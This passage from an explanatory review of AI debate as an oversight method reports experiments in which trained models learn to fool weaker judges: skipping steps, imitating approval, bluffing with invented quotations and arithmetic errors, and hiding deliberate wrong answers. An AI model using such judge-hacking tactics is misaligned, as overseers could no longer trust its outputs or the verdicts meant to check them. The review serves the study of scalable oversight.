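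Some mathematical claims meet this condition. For example, multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) takes a lot of computation, but Freivalds' test can check the result with a much smaller random calculation. A wrong result fails the test at least half the time. The table shows the effect of the person's own mistakes, assuming the model always gives adequate answers.

| Chance that the person does each check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
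|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | about 95% |
| 90% | 6 | about 53% |

As in the random-check protocol, extra checks also give true claims more chances to fail by accident, so small checks help only if they are much easier to do correctly than one large check. Under this rule, a model can gain by justifying a claim only if the justification gives the person something to test.

This result is a theorem about the judge's errors and does not measure how people behave. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, without human participants, in which one AI model questioned another about its answers to difficult science questions. The answers that were not revised under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

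### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who already knows the answer can make debate look more useful than it is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October. They collected 507 judgments from people recruited online, who chose which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true. In the condition that tested debate directly, the judges then read a debate about the two statements and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which did not know what the judge believed. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.

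The researchers also balanced the judges' general beliefs. For example, about half the judges began with the correct belief that supersonic aircraft had existed, and half believed they never had. The judges might then be asked whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Those who think the aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong. This design lets the researchers test whether debate corrects mistaken judges and whether it misleads those who were right.

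People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, although those judges became more confident. The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the comparison between the groups is less clear than the improvement within the debate group.

AI judges without any instructions about what to believe started from a much higher level.

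| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Without the first measurement, GPT-4o's 85% might have looked like a success for debate. The larger AI models were still far more accurate than people after the debate, probably because their training data had included the relevant facts. This would also mean they had little to learn from a debate.

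The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it had the correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it had the incorrect one, so the debate seems to have strengthened its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across both groups rose from 50% to 60%. The researchers told these judges to argue from an assigned perspective but to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

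Judges were more often correct when they were confident. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, 61% of all judgments made after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This is encouraging for scoring rules like Kosoy's, which use the judge's stated probabilities. Combining people's votes, weighted by confidence, also helped. Group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

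The study measured accuracy without using verified quotations. Its results suggest that people can learn something from claims they have no special means of checking, but they still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time. In the 2023 reading experiments, where judges could trust the quotations, the error rate after a debate was 16%. The questions and debaters also differed, so the lower error rate cannot be attributed to the quotations alone.

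### Debaters who may change sides

The debaters in that study had to defend the statement they were given. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when debaters can concede. They used expert-level questions on which two AI models gave different answers, one of which was right. In one condition, the models had to defend their original answers. In the other, they looked for the premise or step that caused the disagreement and could adopt each other's answer. The weaker AI judge was right 49.2% of the time when the models had to defend their answers and 62.1% of the time when they could concede.

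Demski had hoped that scoring could make debaters concede, but here the models conceded because they were instructed to look for the truth. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, the judge nearly always accepts an answer the debaters agree on, so its accuracy depends mostly on the debaters and very little on its own ability to check. The researchers assume that the models follow their instructions, and say that both methods are similarly vulnerable if a model is dishonest. The result is about accuracy and does not show that a debater who wants to win would gain by conceding or by explaining the disagreement.

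### Arguing against one's own belief

An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), measured which debater won. It used 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions on which four AI models gave stable opinions. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. The study could not measure the judge's accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers.

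All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. The researchers saw this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing, in about 85% of judgments on average when the debaters spoke simultaneously. If the judge's opinions resembled the debaters', a debater would win more often when defending its own opinion, even if it argued equally well for both sides.

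When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without that description, the models rarely abandoned their own views. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings of models.

GPT-5 then compared arguments that the same model had written for each side of a question. It rated those against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they tended to cite more evidence and examples. The models therefore offered more support for the side on which they won less often. This does not show that evidence hurt their chances, because a debater on the less popular side may need more of it, and GPT-5 did not pick the winners. Measuring the effect of evidence on a debater's chances would require varying the evidence while keeping the judge and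 the side the same.

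## What debaters learn when trained to win

Training reinforces whatever earns a debater more reward, so if debaters justify their claims more as training goes on, justification probably helped them win. This inference can be wrong, because justification may increase only because it occurs alongside another habit that wins debates, and training may stop before the debaters find their best strategy. Still, changes in the debaters' behaviour are more direct evidence about their incentives than the judge's accuracy is.

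### Learning to quote

Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to find that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They used questions about stories that the judge could not see. Llama 3 8B, a small model, wrote two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge, an adapted version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in that side. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate.

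The two speeches defended the same answer before the same judge, so the increase suggests that quoting helped an answer win, although the speeches may have differed in other ways. When the researchers trained the model as a consultant, with no opponent, it quoted 70% less, though this change was barely significant. The judge became no more accurate. They suggest that a judge notices missing evidence more easily when the other side has provided some.

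The debaters learned to support their own answers, but their replies to each other made little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading a case for each answer, written by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments.

### Training with no critic

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to write answers to school mathematics problems that a judge would approve, with no opponent arguing against it in training. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The judge approved about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but its approval rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. When training rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did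 not become more lenient.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the same difficulty with a stronger model and harder math problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

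With no critic, the proposer learned to skip steps, write with great confidence and add comments that imitated an approving judge or opponent. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to accept claims that the proposer had not justified, although it had been instructed to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. So a rule that demands justification may have little effect if training also teaches the proposer how to persuade the judge without it.

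In one problem from late in training, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary has already typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and that the secretary would type it first. It then counted the possible sets of the first seven letters that could still be in the pile and answered 2^7, or 128.

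But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some older letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places or be absent, which makes *k* + 2 orders. Adding these up for every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer never defended its assumption, and the judge repeated the argument step by step and approved it.

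Kenton and colleagues also required the proposer to write its solution as short numbered steps, which they hoped the judge would find easier to check. There was still no critic to point out a wrong step. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without this requirement and then fell faster. They speculate that the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics.

### A proposer and a critic trained together

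In the debate runs, the same model played both proposer and critic, and training updated it in both roles. Each player could reason privately before writing. The judge saw only the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct.

| How the proposer earned its reward | Highest accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
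| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Checking the answer against the correct one | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really the higher of the two, but warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled only three runs without a critic and four with one.

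The researchers consider it more important that debate kept its accuracy as training continued, while accuracy without a critic fell. When a task has no known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they cannot tell when to stop training. The researchers also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. This correlation fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

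Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on solutions, so the proposer probably changed less with each step. Slower learning would delay judge hacking even if the critic did nothing, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

The researchers also tested proposers from different points in training against earlier and later critics. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then start lying again.

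### The critic's case against skipped steps

The trained critic relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims the proposer had not justified, and the judge found this convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but these quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression involving three positive numbers. It showed that a certain sum could not be smaller than about 3.62, then calculated its answer as if the sum could equal that value. The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that no three positive numbers satisfying the problem's conditions reach that sum. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and ruled against the proposer, although it never found the correct answer. In another debate, the proposer's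 solution was right, but the critic claimed it misused the rule for geometric sequences. The judge checked the solution again and rejected the objection.

This is good evidence that a critic gains by demanding missing justifications, but weaker evidence that a proposer gains by supplying them. A proposer that expects such objections has a reason to spell out its steps, but Kenton and colleagues did not measure whether proposers did so. They report that proposers were still taking shortcuts late in training. A shortcut does the proposer little harm if the answer is right and the judge can fill in the gap.

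By default, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. In other runs, the critic was instructed to give the strongest evidence against the solution, and it ended up behaving the same way. This happened because a critic that concedes helps the proposer win and gets almost no reward, whereas a quibble that wins one vote in eight earns 0.125. Demski's scoring scheme would have penalised the critic whenever the proposer refuted one of these quibbles, but here a failed objection carried no penalty.

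The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. In some runs, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it complied, though clumsily. In one solution, it wrote in view of the judge that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, it ignored the instructions and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary runs. The researchers suggest that it was easier to win by solving a problem than by defending a false answer. They describe this as a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change than one only following a prompt.

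### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Next, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. The critic mostly stopped examining the mathematics and bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it.

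A bluff of this kind is easy to expose once someone points it out, because the judge can see that the quotation is not in the solution. But in a two-turn debate the critic speaks last, so the proposer cannot respond. When proposers were trained under the weakened judge, adding a third turn for them to reply made the judge more reliable and raised their accuracy nearly to that of proposers trained under the normal judge with a critique alone. The extra turn had made no difference under the normal judge.

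| Debate before the weakened judge | Reliability of the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|
| Solution only | Lowest |
| Solution and critique | Middle |
| Solution, critique and reply | Highest |

The replies fell short of careful justification. Proposers learned to use capital letters and bold type and to accuse the critic of dishonesty. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in these debates. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentatively positive result, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

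In one set of runs with the weakened judge, the critic was told to mislead the judge. It invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this because the critic won by inventing them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as usual, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The reward therefore removed deception only from the proposer, because honest work earned more reward in that role but not in the critic's.

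### How much the critic may write

In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits prevented this, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

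Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably produces judge hacking by default. But a short limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error, so a developer who sets one loses some true objections in order to remove many false ones. The debaters at OpenAI had already found that they could not reliably explain shifting definitions in 250 characters.

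A separate experiment published in 2026 also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, but with a looser limit of 768 tokens per turn, several times the length of Kenton and colleagues' critiques. The proposer became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a proposer trained without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In longer debates, where the critic also had the last turn, it sometimes approved the solution at first and denounced it at the end. A stronger judge resisted these tactics for longer, but they gradually swayed it too.

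Accuracy rose while the judge got worse because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so a proposer benefits from being right whenever the judge approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones before the critic improves, and 20% and 5% afterwards. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still four times as likely to approve a correct solution as a wrong one. The proposer therefore keeps learning mathematics, although the verdict on any single solution has become a poor guide to whether that solution is right.

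Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results mainly to how hard the problems were. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and its judge could assess most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team restricted how much the model could reason. When a critic has few real errors to find, it has little to learn except how to persuade. The models, judges and length limits also differed, and nobody has varied these one at a time, so the experiments cannot show how much each mattered.

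### Whether the critic needs training

Training two debaters is expensive, and it may be unnecessary if an untrained critic protects the judge equally well. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting from many samples instead of training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair of solution and critique. Selecting the solutions that the judge preferred imitated the effect of training the proposer, and selecting the most damaging critiques imitated that of training the critic.

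The method is called best-of-*n*. Someone draws *n* samples from a pool and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool contains *N* solutions and a solution ranks *k*-th from the bottom, the chance of selecting it is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With a pool of 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Raising *n* increases the pressure to please the judge, and the experimenter can do this separately for the proposer and the critic.

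Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. On the programming questions, when there was no critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked most raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference in any of the three areas.

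A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and the proposer won more often, so the replies apparently helped wrong proofs win. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra reasoning, but on Lean the extra reasoning was more useful.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues. In preliminary runs, they found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to be trained along with the proposer. One possible reason for the difference is that training applies more optimization pressure than best-of-*n*, which only selects from what a model already writes, one question at a time. Training can build up a tactic that works on every question, including one that exploits a fixed critic's blind spots.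 A critic that is also being trained can adapt to such a tactic. Arcadia Alignment lists this difference as a limitation of its method, and adds that its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

Its critics also could not reason privately before speaking, so they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to doubt them. Making these critics more damaging may therefore have had less effect than it would have if they could think first.

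A critic also has to convince the judge of what it knows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only if the critic assesses solutions better than the judge does alone. To study whether critics can learn to convince the judge, Kenton and colleagues trained them on correct answers, with the proposer's solutions held fixed. The critic learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

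The researchers suggest that the judge may have given inconsistent verdicts or changed its view too rarely. Either problem would lower the catch rate, even for a critic that detects every false claim. It would also weaken the incentive to be honest, since the critic may learn to bluff faster than it learns to tell the truth.

### When the debaters do not learn the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate, in which the prover splits claims into parts and the estimator judges how likely each part is to be true. They used the same kind of reading questions as Arnesen and his colleagues, and stronger models checked the final claims. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for finding claims where those probabilities were wrong.

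Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the error in its probabilities fluctuated rather than steadily falling. The prover barely changed from the model it started as, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. In a transcript from the medium-sized model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about one half, even though it could read the story.

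This resembles the early stage of training that worried Demski, in which bad splits earn a mostly random reward that cannot teach a debater to split better. Guan and Hou attribute it to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, not just to the models' size. But they list small models, short debates and unreliable checking as limitations, and say the results do not refute the protocol.

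The evidence for a structural cause is weak. The prover hardly changed, so it learned neither to be honest nor to gain from dishonesty. The experiment also trained the estimator directly on labels from the stronger models, whereas the estimator in the original protocol gains whatever the prover loses. Guan and Hou propose making the checks reliable first, then training the estimator on well-formed claims, and then letting the prover and estimator compete. Kenton and colleagues' debaters avoided much of the difficulty because their model could write coherent solutions and critiques before debate training began.

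### Training the judge as well

The judges in the mathematics experiments never changed, so a tactic that fooled them once would keep working. In August 2026, researchers studied judges that learned. They adapted an experiment from the 2018 paper in which a judge identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. In the new version, the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 squares and must say what the image shows. One player sees the whole image, names an answer and reveals squares to support it. In a debate, an opponent chooses some of the squares. The players did not need training because a computer could calculate their best moves, or approximate them when the judge was learning.

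The researchers first used a fixed judge trained on randomly chosen squares. With no opponent, the player named the right answer less often as it became better at choosing squares. Accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, because a skilled player could find rare combinations of squares that misled the judge. With an opponent, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level, but it never rose much above what the same judge achieved by averaging its predictions over every possible choice of squares.

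The researchers then trained judges on the squares that the players actually chose, and debate now had no clear advantage. On handwritten digits, when the judge also saw the player's stated answer, the player was right 94.4% of the time with no opponent. With an opponent, it was right about 93% to 94% of the time when it chose two squares before the opponent chose two, and 88% to 89% when they alternated one square at a time. The trained judge mostly believed the stated answer but gave it a lower score when the squares contradicted it, which was enough to keep the player honest most of the time.

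In the first set of experiments, the opponent may therefore have helped mainly by protecting a naive judge from exploitation. If the same is true in mathematics, a judge who had seen the proposer's tricks before would need the critic less. But the comparison is limited because the players could show evidence but not argue, so they could not split a hard claim into easier ones. In a small test, letting them attach a one-bit message to each square made almost no difference.

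One version of the game used a score like Kosoy's. Both players often named the same digit, and then neither had any reason to reveal informative squares. Demski had predicted this problem. Judges who could not see the stated answers were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than with random squares. When the opponent had to name its answer after all the squares were visible, judges were right 81% to 88% of the time.

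Training a judge this way requires correct labels, and developers who had them could reward the proposer directly for correct answers. Developers could train a judge on questions with known answers and then use it on other questions, but it might not recognise tactics that work only on those.

### Questions without an answer key

All the training runs used tasks with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to measure accuracy. Debate is meant for tasks without known answers. In a post about their study, Kenton and colleagues give the example of writing code that is easy to maintain and also passes its tests. They expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

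Learning to persuade may also carry over between questions more easily than learning to be right. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, models trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those they had practised. The gap in reward between old and new problems was smaller for models trained on the judge's verdict. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model tactics that it uses on other questions too.

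In one respect, the mathematics experiments may have been harder for debate than other tasks, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number, so after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer was still right. If the judge had been ruling on the argument, a serious flaw would have been enough to reject it.

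In mathematics, a critic can gain only so much by demanding more justification, because the judge can often work through a disputed step and find that it was sound. But a critic of a research plan or a policy can always name another undefended assumption, and the judge may be unable to calculate whether it matters. Rewarding every such objection would push proposers to write longer defences without making their conclusions more reliable.
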